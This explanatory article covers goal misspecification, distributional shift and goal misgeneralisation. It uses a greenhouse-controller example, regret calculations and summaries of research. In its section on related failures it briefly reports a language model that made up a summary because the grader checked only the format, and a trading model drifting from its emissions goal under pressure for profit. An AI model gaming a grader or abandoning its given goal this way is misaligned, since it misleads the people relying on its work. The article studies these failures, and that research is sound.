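# When the stated objective no longer matches the task: goal misspecification in autonomous systems under change

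## What does it mean for a stated objective to stop matching the task?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective someone has given it. The objective may be a temperature on a dial, a numerical score, a list of facts to bring about or an instruction in English. People write it down at one moment, with certain surroundings in mind, and the system keeps acting on it afterwards. Objective misspecification occurs when what they wrote differs from what they want done by enough to change which behaviour is best. AI safety researchers count it among the central problems of their field, but it can occur in a device as simple as a thermostat.

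The running example is an invented greenhouse controller. It reads one thermometer in the air above the benches, runs a heater, and opens or shuts the roof vents. The grower has set it to hold 20°C.

The environment is everything the controller acts on (air, plants, glass, weather) and the rules for how its state changes when the heater comes on. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "below 19.5°C, heat". A reward function assigns a number, R(s, a), to each pair of state and action, and the best policy collects the largest total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. A set-point, the value that a controller tries to hold, is simpler than a reward function but can be turned into one, for instance by scoring each minute as minus the distance between the reading and 20°C.

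The stated objective is the goal, reward function, set-point or instruction that the system actually acts on. The intended task is what the people responsible want done now, whether or not they have put it fully into words. The gap between the two is the value lost, as measured by the intended task, when the system optimises the stated objective instead. If V measures that value, π* is the best policy for the intended task and π̂ is the best policy for the stated objective, then the gap is V(π*) − V(π̂). If a grower writes a set-point as 68°F instead of 20°C, the gap is zero because the two temperatures are the same.

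Holding 20°C is point-tracking, in which the system drives one quantity to a specified value and treats any deviation as error. Multi-objective behaviour weighs several objectives, or keeps several quantities at acceptable levels, without fixing one target. A grower who walks the benches checking warmth, damp and the fuel bill behaves this way. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes human values as multiple, competing, changing and highly sensitive to context, which suggests that the grower's real task has several parts even when the instruction contains only one number.

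That number is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure or state. The grower wants healthy plants, and so far the plants have been healthy when the air is at 20°C. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the same problem in trained AI systems, where a proxy goal favours much the same behaviour as the intended goal in the training environment but no longer does in a new one.

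### Four ways to lose the match

The objective may have left something out from the start. The grower never mentioned humidity, so on cold nights the controller shuts the vents to hold 20°C with the least heating. Moisture builds up and mould spreads over the leaves, even though nothing has changed since installation.

The environment can also change. A contractor fits new glazing that lets in more radiant heat, and the leaves are now several degrees hotter than the air around them. The grower's goal hasn't changed and the thermometer is still accurate, but air temperature no longer indicates leaf temperature. Distributional shift is the general term for a difference between the situations a system was designed or trained for and those it now encounters.

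The intended task can also change. If the grower switches to a crop that needs 26°C and nobody adjusts the dial, the old setting becomes a stale objective, one that was right when stated but that nobody has updated since the intended task changed.

In the last case, the thermometer ages and reads 20°C when the air is at 17°C. This is sensor error. The instruction may still be right, since the grower does want 20°C, but the controller can only act on the reading, which is wrong. Context error is closely related. Each measurement is accurate, but the system misjudges its situation, as when it treats a propped-open loading door as a cold spell and runs the heater at full power.

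In all four cases the display reads 20.0°C, so the controller detects no error. But the grower needs a different repair in each case: a limit on humidity in the first, a reassessment of how air and leaf temperature relate in the second, a new temperature setting in the third, and a new thermometer in the fourth. The wrong repair can cause problems later. If she notices that the plants are cold and turns the dial up to 23°C to compensate for the ageing thermometer, the greenhouse will be at the right temperature until someone replaces the thermometer, and then it will be three degrees too warm.

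### Wiener's warning and its condition

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the general worry in a lecture to scientists in December 1959. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he urged people to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" rather than "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's warning applies when people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine after starting it, because its action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody has the data to step in before it is over. He reasoned that people control things through feedback, by looking at a result and correcting it, which takes both time and information. A driver who reacts too slowly to what he senses hits the wall. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he gets no signal of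 where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to an owner who does not know when to use it. An owner can lose control in this way to a machine that is quicker but no more intelligent than he is.

His most practical example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The objective may have been reasonable at first, if bottles were selling then. The owner is ruined because the factory keeps running for six months before he learns of the problem. If he had found out within a day, the same wrong objective would have wasted only a day's bottles.

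Wiener's cases are hypothetical or come from fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how often it operates. He held that the same sort of problem arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. A greenhouse controller that acts every minute under a grower who checks it once a week fits that description well enough, although it does not look like the kind of machine he feared.

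### Why the objective can be wrong on the first day

Careful wording may not be enough to fix the missing humidity. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that people choose a goal by anticipating how the agent will act on it, and that their picture of the agent is often mistaken. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea, but either forgot to say so or didn't consider that the robot might use anything else. Similarly, the grower has opened the vents every morning for years, so when she sets a temperature as the goal, she assumes that fresh air comes with it.

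Their definition treats a state of the world as a set of facts that hold. G_H is the set of facts the person asks for, and G* is the set the person really needs. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has at least one sequence of actions that achieves all of G_H but not all of G*, whether or not it would choose that sequence. By that standard nearly every short instruction is misaligned, so the definition is good for spotting where harm is possible but poor for judging how much to expect, which requires the gap.

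Asking the user "are you sure that is all you need?" does not help much, because people leave out requirements they cannot imagine going unmet, such as that tea should contain water. It works better to ask about one concrete fact, such as whether the user would mind if the tea had no water in it. Mechergui and Sreedharan built a program that looks for such questions. Suppose the user explains how to make the tea, and the explanation includes climbing a ladder, which this robot cannot do. Under the user's mistaken beliefs about the robot, the plan still produces the end state the user expects, good leaves included, and everything the user needs must be part of that state. If the robot can bring about the whole state, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise the program asks about the facts in that state one at a time, starting with those it rates most informative, until it finds a plan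 that is sure to meet the user's needs or establishes that none exists. It needed no questions on 13 of 25 standard planning problems. The result is encouraging, but the "users" were planning models with conditions randomly deleted, and the program had full access to their mistaken beliefs, which it would not have with real users.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) applies the idea to reward functions. A user accepts a reward function when every policy she thinks it could produce meets her expectations. The function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the actual agent violates any of those expectations. For example, the greenhouse controller can hold 20°C perfectly either by airing the house and heating it a little more or by keeping the vents shut. A set-point that rewards both equally is misspecified even on nights when the controller happens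 to air the house.

The same paper gives an example in which an agent has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has them the wrong way round. Any reward function that looks right to her therefore sends the agent to the unsafe state. The paper proves from this that in some cases no reward function both satisfies the user and works for the agent, and concludes that it makes no sense in those cases to search for the one "true" reward behind what she said. Her expectation that the agent will end up safe does still carry over from her picture of the task to the real world. The theorem assumes that her mistake stays uncorrected. Telling her which switch is which would solve the problem, provided that somebody knows she has it wrong.

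Part of the trouble may be the format, and people might do better with plain goals than with tables of scores. *Goal Alignment* assumed that they would. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), which shares a researcher with that paper, tested the assumption with 30 people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, blocks being stacked and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then specified an objective that would produce what they had just seen. They did this once as a goal, by ticking the facts to achieve, and once as a reward function, by scoring combinations of facts and actions. Each scenario was small, with six or seven facts and four or five actions. Two follow-up studies varied the set-up.

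| Specification study | People | Attempts per format | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos also highlight facts that become false | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The researchers had expected goals to outperform rewards. In the main study goals did much worse, mostly because participants listed facts that were true only along the way. For example, they ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot puts the suitcase down at the end, which makes the goal impossible to achieve. The same habit does less harm in a reward function, which can include points for intermediate steps. Once the videos showed which facts stopped being true, the two formats performed about equally, which is the parity that Rani and colleagues report.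 The scoring also slightly favoured rewards, because a reward function that allowed behaviours besides the one in the video still counted as correct, whereas an incomplete goal did not. With those cases removed, rewards are at 37.8% in the main study, still about twice the figure for goals.

Participants still preferred goals. In the main study, specifying reward functions took them about 1.8 times as long as specifying goals, and they rated it more mentally demanding (12.7 against 9.4 on a 20-point scale). Goals were easier to specify for 86.67% of them. The other fifteen people saw a correct specification and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93.3% of the time for goals and 91.1% for rewards. Recognising what an objective leads to seems much easier than writing one, at least with three options to choose from.

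The samples were small, the toy tasks had no element of chance, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. The study also doesn't test the error that *Goal Alignment* describes, because its participants had already watched the behaviour they were to specify and so had no false expectations of the robot. They failed at the later step of turning a known behaviour into a formal objective, and they were more inclined to add unneeded facts than to leave out needed ones. A grower has to get through both steps, and she can't watch beforehand how the system should behave next winter.

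### Failures that resemble misspecification

Misspecification is a property of the objective. Writers often use three other terms loosely for the same problem, but those terms describe what a system does or learns.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that scores highly on the stated objective in a way its designers or users did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, give the example of a language model that was asked to summarise an article, found the file empty and made up a summary after seeing that the scoring code checked only the format. The loophole can also be in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with bugs or missing constraints, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because the two together specify the task.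 A heating controller that learned to warm the thermometer instead of the house would be gaming its set-point, but a controller that holds 20°C when the crop needs 26°C is not exploiting a loophole.

Goal misgeneralisation means that a system learns the wrong goal even though the feedback it learned from was correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It learned to follow an expert that did so, and kept following when the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order. Rewording the objective would not have prevented this, because the reward was correct throughout. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can also generalise badly from an objective that was imperfect to begin with.

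Goal drift is the gradual abandonment of a goal that still applies. In the trading simulation in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a language model manages a fund under instructions to minimise carbon emissions, and drift means that it starts investing in polluting companies after messages from stakeholders who want more profit. A stale objective is the opposite fault, in which the system keeps following an instruction that no longer applies. So nobody can diagnose drift from behaviour alone. If a greenhouse controller moves from 20°C to 26°C unprompted, its temperature log looks the same whether the old crop is still there, in which case the controller has drifted, or the new crop has replaced it, in which case the change is correct.

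## How fast does the gap grow, and how often should the objective be reviewed?

Whatever has changed in the greenhouse, the grower needs to know how much she loses from the wrong setting and how soon she should review it. Both depend on the size of the gap, V(π\*) − V(π̂), which optimisation researchers call regret. The gap depends on both the objective and the environment. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the environment determines the probability of every outcome under each policy, so a new environment can change both what a policy is worth and which policy is best.

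### One objective in two environments

Suppose the grower wants the leaves at 20°C, and her weekly loss is the square of the leaf temperature's error in degrees. Under the old glass the leaves are as warm as the air, so holding the air at 20°C is the best policy and the gap is zero. Under the new glazing the leaves are 4°C hotter than the air. The best policy is now to hold the air at 16°C, but the controller still holds it at 20°C, so the gap is 4² = 16 a week even though the set-point and the task haven't changed.

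A reward function can hide this kind of dependence on the environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces one case to reward shaping, in which a designer adds bonus points for progress. Each state s gets a number Φ(s) for how promising it is, and an action that leads from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount on later rewards. The intermediate bonuses cancel out along any path, so the best policy stays the same. But if the designer writes the bonuses as points for actions, such as opening the vents when the house is damp, their size reflects where each action used to lead. If the vents then jam, the command to open them still earns the points for reaching dry air.

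The problem is general in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a learnt reward with the right best policy in one environment is not guaranteed to have it in another with different transition rules or a different discount factor, though the guarantee does hold if only the starting state changes. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), if the transition rules differ in enough states, the training data may place essentially no constraint on the learnt reward in the new environment. These theorems do not establish how large the gap usually is.

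The size of the gap also depends on whether a proxy's errors are overestimates or underestimates. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) bounds the regret of choosing by a proxy score. Underestimates do little harm as long as the proxy scores at least one good option about right, but a single large overestimate can do serious harm because an optimiser picks whatever scores highest. A proxy can therefore be accurate on average and still produce a large gap.

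### A fixed set-point under drift

Now let the ideal air temperature move. As the plants mature it rises by v = 0.5°C a week, while the set-point stays where the grower left it. After t weeks the error is vt and the loss is accumulating at (vt)² a week. Adding this up over T weeks gives

total loss = ∫₀ᵀ (vt)² dt = v²T³/3.

The loss is 144 after 12 weeks and 1,152 after 24. Doubling the time multiplies the loss by eight, so most of the damage from a neglected setting comes late.

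Other kinds of drift produce much less error. Suppose the ideal takes a random step each week, up or down, with a typical size of s = 0.5°C. The steps partly cancel, so the expected squared error after t weeks is s²t. Summed over T weeks, the expected total is about s²T²/2, which is 18 after 12 weeks and 72 after 24.

If the ideal wanders but tends to return to 20°C, the expected weekly loss stops growing. For example, if each week's deviation is 80% of the last one plus a random push of typical size 0.5°C, the expected loss levels off at 0.25/(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.7. Resetting the dial can do harm in this case, because the current deviation is temporary. If a grower sets the dial to the current ideal and leaves it there, from about the fourth week onwards it does worse on average than 20°C would have done.

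### Choosing the review interval

Return to the steady rise, and suppose that the grower reviews the set-point every τ weeks. Each review finds the true ideal and costs c, in the same units as the loss. Between two reviews she loses v²τ³/3 to drift and pays c once. Dividing by τ gives the average weekly loss:

v²τ²/3 + c/τ.

The first term rises with the interval and the second falls. Setting the derivative, 2v²τ/3 − c/τ², to zero gives the best interval,

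τ\* = (3c/2v²)^(1/3).

With c = 36 and v = 0.5, the best interval τ\* is six weeks. The average loss is then 9, with 3 from drift and 6 from reviewing. If the drift doubles to 1°C a week, the best interval falls only to about 3.8 weeks, because τ\* is proportional to v^(−2/3). These figures are illustrative and use invented costs.

| Review interval | Average weekly loss, drift of 0.5°C a week | Average weekly loss, drift of 1°C a week |
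|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 12.75 | 15 |
| 3.8 weeks | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| 6 weeks | 9 | 18 |
| 12 weeks | 15 | 51 |

Reviewing twice as often as necessary costs less than reviewing half as often as necessary, and the difference grows if the drift is faster than expected. A grower who is unsure of the drift rate v should therefore lean towards a shorter interval.

The rule depends on the drift model. If the ideal follows a random walk, the average loss is s²τ/2 + c/τ and the best interval is √(2c)/s, which is about 17 weeks with the same numbers. If the ideal keeps returning to 20°C, reviewing even once a year gives the same average weekly loss as leaving the dial alone. The six-week interval suits a grower who knows roughly how fast the ideal moves but not in which direction. If she also knows that it is rising steadily, she can programme the set-point to climb by 0.5°C a week and skip most of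 the reviews.

### Systems that follow a moving optimum

Some systems adjust continually instead of waiting for a review. The standard method is gradient descent, in which the system measures the slope of the loss at its current setting and takes a step downhill. Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese (2020), in *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods*, worked out how far it trails behind an optimum that moves by at most v per step. Let α be the step size and μ the least curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply it rises away from its minimum. For step sizes that are not too large, the error eventually stays within

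v/(αμ).

The one-dimensional case shows why. Each step removes a fraction αμ of the error, and then the optimum moves away by v. The error d stops changing when d = (1 − αμ)d + v, which gives d = v/(αμ). If a greenhouse tuner corrected a quarter of its error each week while the ideal temperature rose by 0.5°C, it would settle 2°C behind, with a loss of 4 a week. A fixed set-point would also be 2°C off after four weeks, but its error would keep growing.

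Madden and colleagues show that the bound is tight, since an optimum moving at constant speed in a straight line produces exactly this lag. They also prove a limit on how much better algorithms can reduce the lag. Let κ be the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least, which is large when some settings matter far more than others. Gradient descent with its best step size has an error of at most (κ + 1)v/2. For any method that uses only slopes, there is some sequence of problems, in a space of infinitely many dimensions, on which the error is at least (√κ − 1)v/2. With κ = 100, the two bounds are 50.5v and 4.5v, so another method could have a smaller worst-case error than gradient descent, but no method that uses only slopes can guarantee an error of zero.

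One method deliberately works on an out-of-date loss function. It takes a fixed number of accelerated steps towards that function's optimum, then switches to the latest function and repeats. Its error is within a constant factor of the lower bound, but its guarantee beats gradient descent's only when the condition number κ is above roughly 540. So it can be reasonable for a system to finish work on a slightly stale objective, even if it could update at every step.

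Forecasting helps more when the movement is smooth. *A Simple yet Highly Accurate Prediction-Correction Algorithm for Time-Varying Optimization* (2025) describes a method that predicts where the optimum is going and then corrects the prediction. The grower's programmed climb is a specific case of this approach. The error is of order h^p, where h is the time between samples and p is a whole number that depends on the method. With p = 3, halving h cuts the error bound to about an eighth.

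Real measurements are also noisy, and a system that reacts strongly to each one will chase the noise. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the expected squared error, up to a constant factor, by the sum of a start-up term that fades away, a noise term ασ²/μ and a drift term (v/(αμ))², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the measured slope. A larger step increases the noise term and reduces the drift term. Their best step size, unless it hits a cap set by the greatest curvature, is

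α\* = (2v²/μσ²)^(1/3).

The grower's best review frequency, 1/τ\*, is (2v²/3c)^(1/3), which has the same form with the cost of a review in place of the noise. In both cases, if the drift doubles, it is best to react about 1.6 times as fast or as often, and some loss remains even with the best tuning.

Seeing later observations would not remove that loss either. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, measures movement by summing the squares of the target's successive changes, so a single jump of 6°C counts as 36 and twelve steps of 0.5°C count as 3. He proves a lower bound on the total error for a simple one-dimensional target, which applies even to an estimator that sees every observation before giving any answer. Over a specified range of movement, a well-chosen constant step size keeps the total error within a constant factor of that bound.

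### When no method keeps up

In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) ask how much change a decision-maker can cope with in the worst case. In each of T periods, she picks an action, incurs a cost that depends on it, and receives a noisy measurement of either the cost or its slope. The cost function can change between periods. Her regret is her expected total cost minus that of someone who knows every cost function in advance and picks the best action each time.

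Besbes and colleagues limit the total change in the cost function with a variation budget, V. They measure the change between successive cost functions as the largest difference at any available action, and the sum of these differences over all periods must not exceed V. The change can come in a few large shocks or many small movements.

Their main method is to take an algorithm designed to compete with the best single fixed action, and restart it from scratch every Δ periods. The regret is then at most

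⌈T/Δ⌉ × G(Δ) + 2ΔV,

where G(Δ) is the algorithm's worst regret over one block against the best fixed action for that block. The second term covers the loss from treating the ideal action as fixed within each block. Short blocks leave little time to learn, while long blocks mix old evidence with new. For convex costs (bowl-shaped, so that there are no false valleys) and noisy slopes, G(Δ) grows as √Δ, and the best block length is about (T/V)^(2/3). Over 1,000 periods that means restarting every 100 periods if V = 1 and every 25 if V = 8.

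No method can improve on the resulting growth rates by more than constant or minor logarithmic factors. Strongly convex costs curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

| Costs and feedback | Regret when costs stay fixed | Regret when costs change |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, noisy slope | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex, noisy slope | log T | √(VT) |
| Strongly convex, noisy cost | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

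In every row, if V grows more slowly than T, the regret per period shrinks towards zero over a long enough run. If V grows in proportion to T, it does not, as an example with a coin shows. Suppose there are two cost functions, one lowest at x = 1/2 and the other at x = 1/2 + C, and a fair coin picks one of them in each period after the decision-maker has committed to x. Past flips carry no information about the next, so a longer record or a faster computer would not help her. Her best choice is the midpoint, which is always C/2 from the ideal and gives a loss of C²/4 per period. In a greenhouse, if a coin flip each day made the ideal either 20°C or 22°C, the best setting would be 21°C and the loss would be 1 every day.

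This is a worst-case result about unpredictable change. The loss can still be small, since C may be tiny, and a target that moves steadily forever can be easy to follow once someone has worked out its path. The budget is also crude, because it counts changes in the cost of actions that nobody would consider taking. Chen, Wang and Wang (2017), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures*, give less weight to changes confined to short periods or small parts of the range of actions, and prove matching upper and lower bounds for smooth, strongly convex costs.

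A more practical difficulty is that the decision-maker must know V before she starts. Besbes and colleagues calculate the effect of underestimating it. Suppose she plans for V = 1 over 4,096 periods, with strongly convex costs and noisy cost measurements, but V is actually 8. She restarts every 256 periods instead of every 64, and the guaranteed regret, ignoring constants, rises from 512 to 2,048.

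### Feedback on the intended task

All of these methods receive evidence about the current true cost. Besbes and colleagues assume that the noise in the feedback averages out to zero, and Cutler and colleagues assume the same about the measured slope. Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent whose environment suddenly starts to respond differently to its actions. They add up its regret against the best policy for the old environment until the change, and against the best policy for the new one afterwards. The agent has to discover new behaviour, but it receives the correct reward at every step.

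The greenhouse controller has no such evidence. It can measure only the difference between its reading and 20°C, which is the slope of the stated objective. If it ran gradient descent on that difference, it would settle at 20°C with no tracking error, but the loss on the intended task would still grow as v²T³/3. A better optimiser would not help, because the controller doesn't know the current ideal temperature. In this example, it gets that information only when the grower reviews the setting.

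The quality of her reviews therefore matters as much as their timing. Suppose each review misjudges the ideal by a random error of typical size 2°C, and she relies only on the latest one. This adds 4 to the average weekly loss however often she reviews, so the best interval is still six weeks, where the loss rises from 9 to 13. She could average several reviews, but the ideal moves, and the average would rely on older evidence. Averaging also works less well when errors persist from one observation to the next. In Khodadadian's model, an eightfold increase in his measure of that persistence quadruples the unavoidable error.

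He also offers a method that doesn't require knowing the speed of the drift or the level of noise. It runs several trackers with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have been most accurate. But scoring them requires extra observations of the target itself that are correct on average. For a greenhouse, that would mean regular independent measurements of the temperature the plants need, which is what the grower didn't know.

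The calculations also assume that each week's loss is independent of earlier weeks, so losses stop as soon as someone corrects the setting, but plants don't always recover. If an error of 2.5°C kills the seedlings and the error grows by 0.5°C a week, the grower has at most five weeks to correct it. The six-week review interval that minimises the average loss is therefore a week too long.

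## Why does an objective that worked in testing fail when the environment changes?

A grower can test her controller through a whole year of weather without finding out that its objective is wrong. Under the old glass, the leaves were always as warm as the air, so an objective based on air temperature and one based on leaf temperature would have produced the same heating and the same log. She can conclude from a good result that the controller works under the old glass, but not which objective she should have given it.

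Suppose she is choosing between two formulas for scoring each week. Let a be the number of degrees by which the air differs from 20°C, and l the same for the leaves. Formula A, −(0.9a² + 0.1l²), puts most of the weight on the air. Formula B, −(0.1a² + 0.9l²), puts most of it on the leaves. Under the old glass, l = a, and both formulas reduce to −a². Their scores are identical at every setting, so even testing deliberately bad settings would not reveal a difference. The new glazing makes the leaves 4°C hotter than the air, so l = a + 4 and the formulas no longer always give the same score.

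| Air held at | Old glass, A and B | New glazing, A | New glazing, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16°C | −16 | −14.4 | −1.6 |
| 18°C | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 20°C | 0 | −1.6 | −14.4 |
| 22°C | −4 | −7.2 | −32.8 |

The best air temperature is now 20 − 4w, where w is the weight given to leaf temperature. A controller using formula A (w = 0.1) holds the air at 19.6°C, and one using formula B (w = 0.9) holds it at 16.4°C. If the grower cares only about the leaves, the best air temperature is 16°C, so her weekly loss is 3.6² = 12.96 with formula A and 0.4² = 0.16 with formula B. Another year under the old glass would not have separated the formulas, because they would have kept tying. A single week with the leaves one degree warmer than the air could have separated them if somebody had been measuring the leaves.

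Training sets a system's weights, its internal numbers, by adjusting them until the system scores well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that two sets of weights can both score well on the training data and still lead to different behavior afterwards. Which set training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit just as well.

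Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two necessary conditions for a system to competently pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that transfer, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not in the new environment. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but they don't guarantee the failure. Langosco and colleagues expect inductive bias to determine the outcome in most cases, usually in favour of whatever is easier to learn.

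### Where a change can enter

"The environment changed" can mean several things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate them by writing out the probability of everything that happens in one step:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

Here, s is the state, o is what the agent observes, a is its action, s′ is the next state and r is the reward. A vertical bar means "given", so p(o | s) is the probability of an observation given the state. A distributional shift occurs when at least one of the processes behind these five factors changes.

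In the greenhouse, the starting states change if the grower begins the season in January instead of April. The observations change if someone moves the thermometer next to the door. The dynamics change under the new glazing, because the same heating and weather now lead to different leaf temperatures. The reward changes if a technician reprograms the controller to penalize a degree too cold more than a degree too warm. The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), changes if the controller runs on a cheaper chip whose rounding sometimes makes it pick a different action.

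Ordinary variation, such as nights being colder than days, doesn't count as a change because the same rules produce both. Whether a change is classified as one in starting states or in dynamics also depends on how much the state describes. Wibowo and colleagues classify a new road layout in a driving simulator as a change in starting states, because the layout is fixed when each drive begins. By the same reasoning, new glazing in a greenhouse is a change in starting states if the state description includes the glass, and a change in dynamics otherwise.

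Wibowo and colleagues' definition leaves out shifts that an agent causes by learning. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared the trees in most of its environments and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Wibowo and colleagues would not count this as a shift, because the rules of the environment never changed. Shah and colleagues do, because the agent's own skill led it into situations that its earlier experience did not cover.

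The same effect can occur with a learned reward function. Suppose a program learns to score nights from 1,000 of the grower's records. It scores 999 of them correctly, but gives 100 points too many to the one frosty night when she left the vents open. The average error is only 0.1 points a night, but a controller that optimises this score may open the vents in every frost and could lose almost 100 points each time. The average was small because it was measured on the grower's choices, and the controller makes different ones. If the controller could bring about each situation no more than ten times as often as she did, it would lose at most 1 point a night on average compared with the best policy under that limit. A low training error is therefore reassuring only if the controller stays close to the data.

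### Five changes to one gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues tested each kind of change separately. Their agent moves on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one target, and sees only the cells near it. They trained three standard learning methods, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 400 episodes (separate attempts at the task) and changed one component after episode 250. DQN learns from a store of past experience, while A2C and PPO learn from their current attempts. Just before the change, success rates were 95.8% for DQN, 81.3% for A2C and about 73% for PPO.

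All three methods kept learning after the change. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average success rate over the next 150 episodes, and the second is the rate at the end. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

| Component | What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | 55.3%, 48.4% | 72.4%, 80.8% | 59.3%, 62.4% |
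| Observations | View shifts by one cell in both directions | 44.0%, 61.2% | 55.6%, 65.2% | 75.6%, 90.0% |
| Implementation | Agent picks actions from rounded scores | 86.7%, 77.2% | 82.0%, 78.4% | 80.7%, 82.8% |
| Dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step | 80.4%, 91.2% | 58.5%, 43.6% | 45.8%, 40.4% |
| Reward | Smaller prize and collision penalty, larger cost per move | 74.7%, 68.4% | 62.6%, 60.8% | 67.9%, 62.0% |

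No single kind of shift was the worst for every method. On average, the shifted view was the worst for DQN and A2C, but it barely hurt PPO. PPO did worst with moving obstacles, which DQN largely overcame. By the end, A2C also did worst with moving obstacles, and its success rate had fallen to 43.6%.

Comparisons between rows are only rough, because a view that is off by one cell and obstacles that start moving are not matched in severity. Results also varied widely between runs. Each success rate is a moving average over the previous 50 episodes, so the early figures after the change include episodes from before it and understate the first drop. Some of PPO's rates rose because it was still improving when the change came, but even those stayed below the rates of an agent whose environment had not changed.

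These agents also kept receiving a reward that favoured reaching the target after every change, so they could relearn, which a deployed system may not be able to do. Wibowo and colleagues regroup results from an earlier benchmark of simulated robots whose policies stopped learning before the change. They read the pre-change figures off published graphs, so those are approximate. One learning method, SGQN, controlled a robot hand with a success rate of about 89%, which fell to 32% when the colours of the scene changed a lot and to 51% when the camera moved a lot. Another method, PIE-G, fell from about 86% to 60% with the new colours and to 16% with the new camera position. Testing only one of these changes would therefore have led someone to pick the method that did worse under the other.

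In a separate test, researchers trained policies on one model of robot arm and ran them on two others. All seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their score.

### Skilled behaviour towards the wrong goal

A robot can score low because it lacks skill or because it is skillfully doing something else. Langosco and colleagues built experiments to distinguish the two. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually missing the coin on the way.

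The coin seems to have influenced this agent, though far too little. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and their agent missed it somewhat less often than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses this agent to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, therefore slightly overstates the failure when it describes the agent as ignoring the coin.

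The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced the failure further. In the original training, a program had generated a new layout for each level, which taught the agent to cope with new obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Shah and colleagues found a case that nobody had designed to make an agent fail. The agent described earlier followed a bad guide and visited the coloured spheres in the worst possible order. Its past rewards were part of its input, so it could see the penalties it was collecting, but it kept following the guide and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was less harmful than competently pursuing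 the wrong goal.

When several features fit the training data, different agents may follow different ones. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of trials, preferring colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 new combinations. Shape usually mattered more than colour. These differing results are a reason to be cautious about general rules for predicting which feature an agent will follow.

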